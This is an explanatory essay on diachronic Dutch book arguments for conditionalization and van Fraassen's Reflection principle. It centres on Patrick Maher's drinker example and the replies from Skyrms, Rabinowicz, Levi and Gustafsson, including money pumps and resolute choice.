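# Maher's critique of diachronic Dutch books and the Reflection principle

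## How is a bookie supposed to profit from someone who distrusts her future beliefs?

A diachronic Dutch book is a series of bets that a bookie offers one person at different times. She finds each bet acceptable when he offers it, but together the bets lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers of probability have used such books to defend two principles about belief over time. Conditionalization is a rule for revising degrees of belief after learning something new. Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen named, is the principle that a person should trust the degrees of belief she will hold later. In both cases, the philosophers argue that anyone who breaks the principle exposes herself to a sure loss, which a rational person would not do.

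The bookie offers a series of bets, each of which looks like a good deal when it is offered. Patrick Maher replied in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) and *Betting on Theories* (1993) that a person who foresees the later bet will refuse the first one.

### Credences as prices

Bayesian theory represents how strongly a person believes something by a number between 0 and 1, called her credence. Bayesians usually interpret this number in terms of betting. In *Temporal coherence*, the statistician Michael Goldstein takes a person's credence in B to be the price she would consider fair for a ticket that pays 1 if B is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket on rain at 0.70.

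Your conditional credence in B given A, written p(B | A), is your fair price for a ticket on B that is refunded if A turns out false. It equals p(A and B) divided by p(A). You set this price today, and Goldstein warns against confusing it with the price you will set for B after learning that A is true. The definition doesn't link the two prices, and a diachronic Dutch book exploits a difference between them.

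The agent decides whether to take a bet by calculating its expected utility. Utility is how much she values an outcome, which for small sums we can measure in money. A bet's expected utility is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by her credence that she will receive it. She considers a bet fair if its expected utility is zero and favourable if it is above zero. In these arguments, she accepts any bet that is fair or favourable.

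In an ordinary Dutch book, all the bets are placed at one time. In a very simple example from Zollman and Dorst's *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (2024), an agent has a credence of 0.75 that a coin will land heads and 0.75 that it will land tails. A bookie sells her a ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.50. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so she loses 0.50 however the coin lands. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts how Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti generalized the point in the 1920s and 1930s. An agent whose credences break the axioms of probability is always vulnerable to some book of this kind. Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955. If her credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at her own prices, all placed at one time, guarantees her a loss.

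Zollman and Dorst give the bookie the same evidence as the agent, so he has to build the book from her own betting prices. If he had already seen how the coin landed, he could take money from anybody, and his profit would not be evidence of a fault in her credences.

### Lewis's book against a deviant rule

Conditionalization says that if your credences are now p, and you then learn E and nothing else, your new credences q should satisfy

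q(A) = p(A | E), for every proposition A.

Once you know that E is true, your price for a plain ticket on A should equal today's price for a ticket on A that is void unless E holds.

The axioms of probability do not force anyone to do this, since they govern credences at a single time. A person could satisfy them on Monday and again on Wednesday with no connection at all between the two sets of numbers. David Lewis found a book that closes the gap, and Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, states it compactly. (Skyrms calls the agent the "bookie", because she posts the prices, and calls her exploiter the "bettor". Most other writers use "bookie" for the exploiter.)

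The agent has a publicly known updating rule that assigns a new set of prices to each observation she might make. There are finitely many possible observations, and she gives each a positive credence beforehand. She trades at her present prices today, makes her observation tomorrow, and trades again the day after at the prices her rule assigns to that observation.

Suppose that after she observes E, her rule will set her credence in A below p(A | E) by some amount δ. For example, let p(E) = 1/2 and p(A | E) = 3/4, and let the rule give A a credence of 1/2 after E, so that δ = 1/4. The bookie first sells her three tickets today, each at her fair price.

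| Ticket | What it pays | Her fair price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if A and E are both true | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 if E is false | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 if E is true | 1/8 |

She has now spent 7/8. If E turns out false, the bookie does nothing more. If E turns out true, he offers to buy from her a ticket that pays 1 if A is true. By then her rule has lowered her credence in A to 1/2, so she sells the ticket for 1/2.

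| | E false | E true, A true | E true, A false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three tickets | -7/8 | -7/8 | -7/8 |
| Ticket 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Ticket 2 | +3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket 3 | 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| Later sale of a ticket on A | no sale | +1/2 - 1 | +1/2 |
| Total | -1/8 | -1/8 | -1/8 |

The trick is easier to see if we treat the first two tickets as a pair. Together they cost 3/4, and she gets the 3/4 back if E is false, so the pair is equivalent to the conditional ticket on A. If E is true, she is left with a claim on A that cost her 3/4, and she sells it for 1/2. She therefore loses 1/4 if E is true and nothing if E is false, which is not yet a sure loss. Ticket 3 costs her 1/8 in every case and pays 1/4 only if E is true, which turns the possible loss of 1/4 into a certain loss of 1/8.

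In general, her loss is δ × p(E). If her rule sets the credence in A too high instead of too low, the bookie takes the opposite side of every bet. The bets are only just fair, but Skyrms points out that the bookie can add a small premium to each transaction and still come out ahead. The example has at most four transactions and a profit of 1/8, so he could pay her any premium under 1/32 each time, and she would regard every deal as strictly favourable.

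The bookie doesn't need to know whether E will happen. He can plan the whole sequence of bets from her prices and her published rule, and he learns about E when she does.

An agent who conditionalizes is safe in this set-up if her credences today obey the axioms. Skyrms showed in 1987 that a bookie who bets with such an agent at two times can achieve nothing that he couldn't achieve by betting today alone, and de Finetti's result rules out a sure loss from today's bets. So conditionalization is the only rule the agent could publish that no bookie can exploit in this way.

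### The drinker's book

Reflection is a constraint on what a person thinks now about the opinions she will have later. In words, her present credence in A, on the supposition that her later credence in A will be r, should itself be r. In symbols, with p for her credences now and q for her credences later,

p(A | q(A) = r) = r,

whenever she gives some positive credence to the possibility that q(A) will be r. If she supposes that by Friday she will be 80% confident of a wet weekend, then on that supposition she should be 80% confident today. Zollman and Dorst work with a version in terms of averages, on which her credence now should equal the credence she expects to have. If she thinks it equally likely that she will end up at 0.6 or at 0.2, she should now be at 0.4.

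This is hard to dispute for someone who expects to gather evidence and weigh it properly. Maher illustrates the Dutch book with someone who doesn't expect to do that. Let D be the proposition "I can drive safely after ten drinks", and let R be "I will be drunk and sure of D". While sober, the agent is certain that D is false, and she remains certain on the supposition that R is true, so p(D | R) = 0. Once drunk, she will be certain that D is true, so q(D) = 1. Reflection requires p(D | R) to be 1 as well, so her violation is as large as possible. Maher chooses extreme values to keep the arithmetic simple, but milder ones would lead to the same result. He also supposes that she gives herself an even chance of having the ten drinks tonight, so p(R) = 1/2.

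While she is sober the bookie offers her a bet, b1. She loses 2 if D and R are both true, wins 2 if R is true and D is false, and loses 1 if R is false. Her credences in those three outcomes are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the expected utility of b1 is therefore

0 × (-2) + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (-1) = 1/2.

She expects to gain from the first bet, and the bookie counts on her accepting it. If she stays sober, he offers nothing more. If she gets drunk, he offers a second bet, b2, on which she wins 1 if D is true and loses 3 if D is false. She is now certain of D, so b2 looks to her like a sure gain of 1, and she accepts it.

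| What happens | b1 | b2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R false (she does not get drunk) | -1 | not offered | -1 |
| R true, D true | -2 | +1 | -1 |
| R true, D false | +2 | -3 | -1 |

She loses 1 in every case, even if she can drive safely after ten drinks or doesn't drink at all.

This is Lewis's construction, though that is hard to see because b1 combines two bets. The first is an even-money bet of 1 that R is true. The second is a bet against D, which wins her 1 if D is false, loses her 3 if D is true, and is called off if R is false. When she is drunk, b2 offers her the opposite bet on the same terms, so she wins 1 if D is true and loses 3 if it is false. Together, the bets against and on D lose her 2 whether or not D is true. The bet on R wins back 1 if she gets drunk and loses 1 if she does not, so she loses 1 either way. Presentations of the argument usually keep the two parts of b1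 separate. Maher merges them so that nobody can object that an agent might find each of two bets acceptable without finding the pair acceptable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out a general version of this strategy, in which the bookie uses Lewis's tickets but replaces E with "my later credence in A will be r". Suppose her present credence in A, given that E is true, is x, and x is greater than r. The bookie sells her the tickets today and, if her credence reaches r, buys back a ticket on A at price r. His sure profit is (x - r) times her present credence that it will reach r. If x is less than r, he reverses the bets. With a one-unit ticket and exactly fair prices, the drinker would lose 1/2. Maher uses larger stakes and gives her better than fair terms on both bets, and she still loses 1.

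The drinker's bookie must be able to tell, when the time comes, what her credence in D has become. Rescorla calls this the credal access assumption. Lewis's bookie did not need this access, but he did need to see whether E was true.

### Where the arguments came from

Paul Teller published Lewis's argument in 1973, in the article "Conditionalization and Observation", crediting Lewis. Lewis's own treatment did not appear until 1999. Goldstein published the Dutch book argument for Reflection in 1983, and van Fraassen did so in "Belief and the Will" in 1984. According to Maher, Goldstein was actually defending a somewhat stronger condition than Reflection, but by the same argument.

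The bookie is a fiction, as Zollman and Dorst remark, representing the worst series of decisions an agent might face. Lewis and Teller counted the sure loss against the credences that made it possible, much as Ramsey and de Finetti had done with bets at a single time, and concluded that a rational agent updates by conditionalization. Goldstein and van Fraassen similarly concluded that a rational agent satisfies Reflection. Maher reports that van Fraassen also defended Reflection on the grounds that stating a credence is a kind of commitment, and that a person who will not stand behind her own future credences undermines her integrity, like someone who admits that she might promise to marry and then not do it.

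If they are right, the drinker is irrational while she is still sober. To satisfy Reflection, she would have to be certain of D on the supposition that R is true. Since her credence in R is 1/2, her credence in D would then have to be at least 1/2, which means thinking, before her first drink, that she is at least as likely as not to be able to drive safely after ten.

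## Why does Maher say the agent would refuse the first bet?

Common sense is on the drinker's side. She knows what ten drinks will do to her judgement, and it seems right for her to discount in advance whatever she will then believe about her driving. Maher makes the example more awkward for Reflection by changing one number. Suppose she is sure that she will have the ten drinks tonight, perhaps because somebody is going to force them on her. Her credence in R, the proposition that she will be drunk and sure of D, rises from 1/2 to 1. Then

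p(D) = p(D | R) = q(D) = 1.

The first step holds because supposing something she is already certain of doesn't change her probabilities. The second step applies Reflection, and the third just describes her when drunk. So Reflection requires her to be certain, while sober, that she can drive safely after ten drinks.

This example seems to prove that rationality does not require Reflection, which contradicts the apparent result of the Dutch book argument. Maher concludes that the mistake must be in the Dutch book argument, but first he answers two possible defenses of Reflection. A defender might say that the drunk woman will be a different person. R is the proposition that the agent herself will hold the credences q, so if she were sure that the drunk would be someone else, her credence in R would be zero and Reflection would not apply. But she would have to be completely sure, and Maher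 knows of nobody who gives any real credence to the idea that ten drinks would destroy her personal identity. The defender might instead accept the consequence. Maher replies that the defender must then also accept that rationality can require someone to take a mind-altering drug before betting on a coin toss.

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen objects that the example is an unrealistic cliché, because nobody is totally sure how drinking will affect them, and it sometimes causes depression or underconfidence. But the example doesn't need total certainty. If the agent is 90% sure of R, Reflection still requires her credence in D to be at least 0.9.

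### The decision tree

Maher draws the drinker's situation as a decision tree with two choice nodes, because she decides on b2 only after she has accepted b1 and got drunk. He again gives her an even chance of drinking. At node 1 she accepts or refuses b1. If she refuses, she ends with 0. If she accepts and stays sober, she ends with -1. If she accepts and gets drunk, she reaches node 2, where she accepts or refuses b2.

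At node 2 she already holds b1, so refusing b2 leaves her with b1 alone, which loses 2 if D is true and wins 2 if D is false. If she accepts b2, she loses 1 in total either way. She ranks these two options differently under her sober credences than under her drunk ones.

| Choice at node 2 | Expected total by her sober credences | Expected total by her drunk credences |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse b2 | +2 | -2 |
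| Accept b2 | -1 | -1 |

While sober, she thinks she ought to refuse b2 and keep her winnings. Once drunk, she will be certain that she can drive safely and that she has therefore lost 2 on b1. She will take b2 because she will see it as a chance to win half of that back.

At node 1 she can predict all this. The calculation that made b1 worth +1/2 included a win of 2 if she got drunk, but she now knows that she would not keep that win. If she accepts b1, she will end with -1 whether or not she gets drunk, so b1 is worth -1 to her. Refusing it is worth 0, so she refuses, and the bookie makes nothing.

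A Dutch book guarantees a loss. An agent who foresees that accepting the first bet will commit her to the whole book must therefore value that bet at minus the guaranteed loss, whatever the stakes and whatever her credences. The bookie could pay her to accept it, but a payment large enough to tempt her would wipe out his profit.

Decision theorists call someone who reasons this way a sophisticated chooser. She predicts what she will do at her last choice, uses that prediction to evaluate the choice before it, and works backwards to the present, a procedure called backward induction. As Rabinowicz explains in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, this requires her to trust that she will choose rationally given whatever credences she has at the time. The drinker can expect that of herself even though she thinks her later credence in D will be badly wrong.

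Her best plan would be to accept b1 now and refuse b2 later, which is worth +1/2 by her sober credences. But she can't choose that plan at node 1. In a 2002 article that Rabinowicz discusses, the philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that an agent in this position "can only predict what he will do" later. If she could leave her money with a friend who would refuse to let her bet while drunk, b1 would again be worth +1/2 and she should accept it.

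Van Fraassen's 1995 paper gives the example of a little boy named Pierino, who values one block as much as three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. Today he sells three marbles for one block. Next year he buys the marbles back for nine blocks, which leaves him eight blocks poorer. Van Fraassen considers two replies. Perhaps a year of playing with the extra block was worth the loss, or perhaps Pierino will refuse to buy the marbles back. Both replies contradict the story, which stipulates that he is indifferent to each trade when it comes. Maher answers that Pierino can refuse the first trade. He is indifferent between three marbles and one block when nothing further depends on the exchange. If it will lead to the second trade, he has a good reason to keep his marbles.

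### Should the agent know the bookie's plan?

Skyrms sums up Maher's objection as the claim that the agent will "see it coming", but thinks it is misleading to call this a mistake in the original argument. In the theorem about conditionalization, the agent posts her prices and honours them. She cannot withdraw a price when she learns what a customer intends to do next, and the customer does not have to tell her. Under these rules, the bookie does make a profit.

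So the theorem stands, and Maher's objection is best understood as concerning what it proves. A person who must trade at her posted prices, even when she can see that she will lose money, may lose it because of that rule rather than her beliefs. Rabinowicz gives a good reason for allowing her to look ahead. The argument is supposed to show that violating Reflection is bad for her by her own standards, so she should know at least as much as the bookie, including any definite plan he has. A bookie who keeps his second offer secret has an unfair advantage, like one who has already seen how the coin landed.

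### A tax on winning

This may be hard to combine with the betting interpretation of credence, on which her credences are the prices at which she is willing to bet. If she turns down a bet that is favourable at those prices, perhaps they were not her credences.

Maher answers with an analogy. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 1/2, and I offer you a bet in which you win 1 if it rains and lose 1 if it doesn't. You would normally consider this fair. But if you have to pay 30% tax on your winnings and can't deduct your losses, you stand to win 0.70 or lose 1, so the bet is worth -0.15 to you. You should turn it down, even though your credence in rain is still 1/2, because the tax makes the odds worse than even for you.

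From the sober agent's point of view, b2 is a tax of this kind. If she gets drunk, she expects to win 2 on b1, and b2 will then cost her 3. She refuses b1 because of this tax, so her refusal gives us no reason to revise our estimate of her credences in R and D. We would learn those from bets with no second bet attached. Maher thinks that careful Bayesians have always allowed for this sort of thing, and he cites Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, who advised "Look before you leap" in 1954.

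### Two attempts to repair the book

So far, the agent has been sure that b2 will follow. Perhaps the bookie could still catch her if she had doubts about it. Let r be her credence that he will offer b2 if she accepts b1 and gets drunk. In that case she now expects to lose 1 if he makes the offer and to win 2 if he doesn't, so b1 is worth

1/2 × (-1) + 1/2 × [r × (-1) + (1 - r) × 2] = 1/2 - 3r/2.

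The expected value of b1 is positive when r, her probability that the second offer will be made, is below 1/3. If r is 1/4, b1 is worth 1/8 to her and she should accept it. If the bookie then makes the second offer, she will lose 1.

Maher grants this, but points out that the loss is no longer certain. The agent took a gamble with a positive expected value, and it is not irrational to risk a loss for a sufficient reward. The bookie can now make her lose whenever he likes, but Maher's neighbour could likewise shoot him as he walks past the house, and Maher is not irrational to go for a walk. The bookie may have decided from the beginning to offer b2, so that her loss was certain from his point of view, but then he knew something about the bets that she did not.

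The second repair is to deny that a rational person can make the kind of prediction Maher's argument depends on. The drinker refuses b1 because she foresees later making a choice that she now considers bad. If rational people never foresee such choices, she is already irrational. Maher has two replies. The first is that the claim is false, because a rational person can foresee that someone might drug her against her will, and she doesn't have to approve now of the choices she would make under the drug's influence.

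His second reply is that the claim restates Reflection, so a Dutch book argument for Reflection that uses it as a premise is circular. The choices she will make when drunk depend on q, while the choices she now thinks would be best in that situation depend on her present credences given R. These choices will match for every possible bet only if p(A | R) = q(A) for every proposition A, which is what Reflection requires.

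I find the second reply stronger because it doesn't rely on our intuitions about drugs. Even someone who thinks rationality requires Reflection should want an argument for it that doesn't assume it.

### Credences as commitments

Van Fraassen also has a defence of Reflection that doesn't depend on bets. He argues that a person of integrity stands behind her future credences as she would behind a promise to marry.

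Maher agrees that a credence is a kind of commitment, but he thinks it concerns only present choices. An agent who thinks rain more likely than not is committed to preferring, now, a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it doesn't. She has not promised to have the same preference next week. When she is drunk and accepts b2, she will be acting as her credences at the time commit her to act, so she does not expect to break any commitment. Maher instead compares her to someone who says "if I decided to marry you, I would be making a foolish choice". Saying this may be unkind, but it doesn't show a lack of integrity.

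By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on Dutch books, which he thought rested on a possibly too simple model of decision-making. He kept the defence of Reflection that appeals to integrity and developed it with a joke about a scientist. Her team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism. She is not a materialist, but she learns that she will have the deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks that, if asked whether she will become a materialist, she should first answer that, now that she knows about the danger, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency is too strong for that, she will no longer be in control of what she says, and her behaviour will be "a sad parody of epistemic activity". Reflection applies only to opinions that are genuinely hers, so it does not require her to trust the ones the deficiency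 causes.

Van Fraassen can therefore reply to the drinker case in two ways. On his view, if she can correct for the confidence that comes with drink, she should commit herself to doing so. If she can't, her drunken certainty is not a real opinion. Maher's drinker fits neither description, since she expects to be overconfident and regards the overconfidence as her own. Van Fraassen admits a slippery slope from his clearest cases to ones that this defence does not clearly cover.

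Whatever its merits, the defence doesn't save the Dutch book argument. The bookie needs her to accept b2, and he makes the same profit whether or not her certainty counts as a genuine opinion. If his profit proved that she should trust her later credences, it would also prove that she should trust credences planted by a hypnotist, and van Fraassen excludes those.

### Levi and Christensen

Maher credits the point about foresight to Levi, who made it in "The Demons of Decision" (1987) while discussing what he called "Case 2". Maher's article set it out explicitly as a sequential decision problem. According to Skyrms, the point also interested Levi because he wanted to resist the doctrine that conditionalization is the only legitimate way to revise credences. Rabinowicz reports that Levi came to accept Dutch book arguments in which all the bets are offered at once, and to reject all diachronic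 ones.

*Betting on Theories* (Cambridge University Press, 1993) places Maher's work on changes of belief within a larger account of when it is rational to accept a scientific theory. Skyrms recommends the book and the article for their discussions of how to weigh the drawbacks of coherence against its benefits. Ulysses could make his credences coherent over time by deciding in advance to believe whatever the Sirens' song would make him believe, but he would then steer onto the rocks. Skyrms agrees with Maher that rationality does not require coherence when it would lead to such a result.

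David Christensen attacked the same argument on different grounds in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991). He grants that the bookie can exploit someone who violates Reflection, but denies that this makes her irrational. He compares her to a married couple who disagree. Suppose a husband values a ticket on rain at 0.75 and his wife values it at 0.50. A bookie can sell the ticket to him for 0.75 and buy one from her for 0.50, leaving the couple 0.25 poorer whether or not it rains. Neither of them has to be irrational, since two reasonable people can have different opinions. Christensen thinks that one person's opinions at two different times can also differ without irrationality.

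Maher found Christensen's objection persuasive but thought he didn't need it, because an agent who looks ahead is not open to exploitation. Christensen's objection would still apply if a bookie found a way to make her foresight useless, whereas Maher's depends on her being able to avoid exploitation by refusing b1.

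## Does looking ahead help if the bookie returns anyway?

Maher's agent refuses the first bet because she expects refusal to leave her with 0. She is right only if the bookie makes no more offers after she refuses. Skyrms points out that Lewis's bookie has no reason to stop. The bookie plans to offer to buy a ticket on A whenever E turns out true, regardless of what she bought from him earlier. A bookie who sticks to such a plan is called persistent.

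Skyrms's reply concerns conditionalization, and the numbers from Lewis's Dutch book can illustrate it. Suppose the agent refuses all three tickets today. If E is false, she ends with 0. If E is true, the bookie offers her 1/2 for a ticket on A, and she sells it because her rule has lowered her credence in A to 1/2. By today's credences, that ticket is worth 3/4 if E is true, so she expects to lose 1/4 on the sale. Since E has an even chance of being true, her expected loss from refusing today is 1/8, the same amount she loses by accepting.

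| | E false | E true, A true | E true, A false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the three tickets | -1/8 | -1/8 | -1/8 | -1/8 |
| Refuse them | 0 | -1/2 | +1/2 | -1/8 |

The totals are equal because today's tickets are fair at her present prices, so buying them doesn't change her expected total. Her whole expected loss comes from the later sale, which she will make whether or not she buys the tickets, and buying them only turns an uncertain loss into a certain one.

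The bookie can break the tie by paying her a small premium, say 0.01, for every transaction. She collects at least three premiums if she buys the tickets and at most one if she refuses, so her expected loss is 0.09 if she buys and 0.12 if she refuses. She therefore buys them, knowing that she will lose money whatever happens, so, as Skyrms puts it, "Seeing it coming" does not help.

### Would the bookie really come back?

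The agent could ignore the bookie's threat to return if returning would cost him money. Game theorists call a threat credible if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Skyrms supposes that the bookie starts with the same credences as the agent and updates by conditionalization. After learning E, he values a ticket on A at 3/4, and she will sell him one for 1/2, so he expects to gain 1/4 by returning, even if she refused to deal with him the day before.

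Skyrms then lets the agent choose her updating rule before betting starts. If she chooses conditionalization, she and the bookie always agree on prices, and neither can expect to profit from the other. With any other rule, the bookie expects to gain at her expense. So conditionalization is her best choice by her initial credences.

He doesn't conclude that everyone must always conditionalize. He grants Levi that Lewis's proof applies to a very special situation. The proof doesn't show that an agent must have an updating rule, and other situations need other models. He sides with Maher about Ulysses, and finds it odd to revise your credences today so that tomorrow's change will count as conditionalization, because today's revision is also a change of belief. He thanks Maher for comments on a draft and says he believes the three of them are "now in substantial agreement", though they may still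 differ in emphasis and terminology.

### The drinker and the persistent bookie

Skyrms didn't discuss Reflection, but we can apply his reply to Maher's drinker. Suppose the bookie will offer b2 whenever she gets drunk, even if she has refused b1. She will accept it, and by her sober credences it will cost her 3. Since she has an even chance of getting drunk, refusing b1 is now worth

1/2 × (-3) + 1/2 × 0 = -1.5.

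Accepting b1 is still worth -1, so she accepts it and knowingly takes the sure loss.

| | Stays sober | Gets drunk, can drive safely | Gets drunk, cannot drive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept b1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Refuse b1 | 0 | +1 | -3 |

Maher compared b2 to a tax on the agent's winnings from b1. When the bookie is persistent, she has to pay the tax even if she doesn't take b1, so the tax gives her no reason to refuse b1.

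Accepting b1 can be better even if she isn't certain that he will return. Suppose she is sure he will offer b2 if she accepts b1 and gets drunk, and has a credence of s that he will offer it if she refuses b1 and gets drunk. Refusing is then worth -1.5 × s, so accepting is better whenever s is above 2/3. If she thinks he is equally likely to offer b2 whether she accepts or refuses b1, accepting is better by 1/2, whatever that likelihood is. Maher's argument therefore requires that refusing b1 make him sufficiently less likely to offer b2.

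Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, extends Skyrms's reply to violations of Reflection in general. He assumes that the agent believes her choice now won't affect the later offer, and that she expects to respond to that offer in the same way whatever she chooses now. If so, she should accept any first bet that is favourable by her present credences, since it improves her prospects and changes nothing else. She doesn't have to predict whether she will accept the later offer.

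He uses an example of Christensen's in which the agent suspects that she will become too sceptical about A. She has a credence of 1/5 that her later credence in A will be 1/2 or less, and on that supposition her present credence in A is 3/4. If her credence falls that far, the bookie will offer her 10 for a ticket that pays 20 if A is true. On the same supposition, she now values that ticket at 15, so she expects the later offer to cost her 1/5 × 5 = 1. The bookie also offers her two fair bets today, which would turn this expected loss into a certain loss of 1. She will accept them if he adds a small reward to each.

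The drinker can satisfy both assumptions. She will want b2 when drunk whether or not she holds b1, and a bookie who shares her sober credences will want to return because he will expect to win 3 from b2.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) notes that van Fraassen never stated the assumption that the bookie might return, and that Lewis's argument didn't emphasise it, which left room for Levi's and Maher's objection. Rabinowicz had finished that paper, in which a persistent exploiter targets people with cyclic preferences, before he learned of Skyrms's reply.

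### Money pumps

A person has cyclic preferences if, for example, she prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar in her coffee. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she prefers one lump (x) to two (z), and two to three (y). But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

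A money pump exploits these preferences. She starts with x and pays a small fee, ε, to trade it for y. She then pays the same fee to trade y for z, and again to trade z for x. She ends up with the cup she started with, but she has paid three fees.

Looking ahead saves her if the offers stop as soon as she refuses one. She knows that she would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with x - 3ε. She prefers y - ε to that, so she would refuse the second trade. Accepting the first trade would therefore leave her with y - ε, which she prefers to x, so she accepts it and then stops.

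Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that a sophisticated chooser would escape in this way, but in 1997 he found a pump that she can't escape. The exploiter makes three offers in all and repeats any offer that she refuses, so what she ends up with depends only on how many times she trades.

| Number of trades | What she ends with |
|---|---|
| 0 | x |
| 1 | y - ε |
| 2 | z - 2ε |
| 3 | x - 3ε |

She prefers each outcome to the one directly above it. At the last offer, she will therefore trade whatever she holds. At the second offer, she knows she will trade once more anyway, so trading now moves her one row further down the table, which she prefers. At the first offer, she expects to make two more trades whatever she does, so she chooses between z - 2ε and x - 3ε. She prefers x - 3ε, so she trades at every stage and ends up with x minus three fees. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with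 longer cycles and any number of rounds, as long as the fees stay too small to reverse her preferences.

According to Rabinowicz, this pump relies on backward induction, while Skyrms's book doesn't. Skyrms's agent will receive the same later offer whether or not she buys today's tickets, so it's natural to assume she will respond to it the same way in both cases. In the money pump, the later offers depend on what the agent holds by then, and she has to work out what she would do in each case. If she expected to trade only once after refusing the first offer, she would compare y - ε with x - 3ε and refuse.

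Backward induction is controversial because it asks the agent to trust her own future rationality even in situations she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a different series of offers. The exploiter first offers to go away and let her keep x for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers her z for x. If she refuses that too, he offers her y for x. The dealings end once she accepts an offer.

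She would take y at the third offer because she prefers it to x. At the second, she would take z because she prefers it to y, which she would otherwise end up with. At the first, she therefore chooses between paying the fee to keep x and ending up with z, and she pays. She could have kept x without paying by refusing all three offers.

This argument doesn't require her to trust herself after an irrational choice. If refusing the fee were rational, she would still trust her own rationality at the second offer, and would take z. But she prefers x minus the fee to z, so refusing the fee is not rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that similarly weak assumptions are enough to defend the Dutch book that Skyrms constructs against people who don't conditionalize.

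### A tax on her preferences

Levi (2002), in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, argued that none of this proves the agent irrational. When a bookie offers all the bets in a Dutch book at once, the agent could refuse them all and be better off whatever happens. If she accepts them, she has chosen an option that is worse in every case than another she had. The persistent bookie's victim never does this. At the start, the drinker can only accept or refuse b1, and refusing is better in some cases and worse in others. Refusing both bets would be better than a sure loss of 1, but she can't choose that while sober, because she will decide about b2 when she is drunk.

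Levi accepts that a person with cyclic preferences can lose money because of them, but he calls this a tax. Someone who changed her preferences to avoid the tax would be like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Changing them may sometimes be a good idea, but Levi doesn't think rationality requires it.

Rabinowicz replied by changing the example. Suppose the agent could decide at the start how to respond to every offer, and would stick to her decision, but in fact she considers each offer only when it arrives. She could then refuse everything, just as she could if the bookie offered all the bets at once. Even when the bets come all at once, she loses only because she considers them one by one, since anyone who could add up the whole package would refuse it. Rabinowicz concludes that Levi cannot accept Dutch book arguments in which all the bets come at once and reject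 those in which the bets are spread over time.

Levi replied in 2006 that if she can consider the whole sequence, failing to do so is itself irrational, whatever her preferences are. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since people almost never consider every option they have. He treats money-pump and Dutch-book arguments as practical advice for people who make decisions one at a time. They can protect themselves by having acyclic preferences and satisfying Reflection and conditionalization. He thinks this advice is more useful for offers spread over time than for simultaneous ones, because it is easy to consider simultaneous bets together but often hard or impossible to settle future choices in advance.

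Rabinowicz's reply gives little support to the claim that the drinker is irrational. If she could settle in advance what she will do when drunk, she should plan to accept b1 and refuse b2. If she fails to make that plan, we can blame her planning without blaming her for distrusting her drunken judgement. Rabinowicz doesn't find Reflection compelling in itself, and he agrees with Levi that it would be unreasonable to avoid the tax whatever the consequences.

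Satisfying Reflection would cost the drinker more than the tax. Suppose that while still sober she became certain that she could drive safely if she got drunk. She would then refuse b1, but the persistent bookie would still get her to accept b2 when drunk. She would no longer face a sure loss, but she would lose 3 if she got drunk and could not drive safely. By her actual credences, that policy has an expected value of -1.5, while violating Reflection costs her only 1.

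Gustafsson has another reply to Levi, which works better for money pumps than for Reflection. He agrees that the agent's first choice may be perfectly rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't count on herself to refuse the later offers. In his examples, she has the same cyclic preferences throughout. The drinker, however, can't count on herself to refuse b2 because drink will change her credences, and it's hard to see why that would be a fault in her sober credences.

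### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen proposed another way out, called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses the best plan and carries it out, even at points where she would otherwise have chosen differently. The drinker would plan to accept b1 and refuse b2, and would then refuse b2 when it was offered, so the bookie would gain nothing by persisting. A resolute person with cyclic preferences could decide to keep x and refuse every trade, if she can settle on x when she considers all the outcomes together.

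Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a useful ability, but doesn't think rationality requires it. Whether a choice is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when she makes it. If she knows she can't control her later choices, she should take that into account now, but lacking that control doesn't make her irrational.

Gustafsson goes further and argues that resolute choice is not a good answer to money pumps at all. If the agent follows her plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, she is choosing irrationally at that moment. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she wants to follow it, she has escaped by giving up the preferences that the money pump was meant to discredit. If adopting it makes her unable to do anything else, she had an option that the original problem didn't include.

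The drinker would benefit from such an option. If a friend held her money, the value of her evening would rise from -1 to +1/2, so she should be willing to pay him up to 1.5. Without the friend, she has to rely on her resolve after ten drinks, when she will be certain that her plan to refuse b2 was based on a mistake about her driving.

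## Does conditionalization fall together with Reflection?

Maher rejects Reflection as a general rule, but he still thinks some changes of belief are better than others. To explain the difference, he starts with two ways of becoming certain how a coin will land.

### What counts as learning

In the first case, you take a drug that will randomly make you certain of heads or of tails. In the second, you ask Persi, a magician who can make the coin land however he likes and who will tell you truthfully what he has decided. You become certain either way, but only Persi teaches you anything about the coin. Conditional on Persi making you certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 1, as Reflection requires. Conditional on the drug making you certain of heads, your credence is still 1/2, so you violate Reflection.

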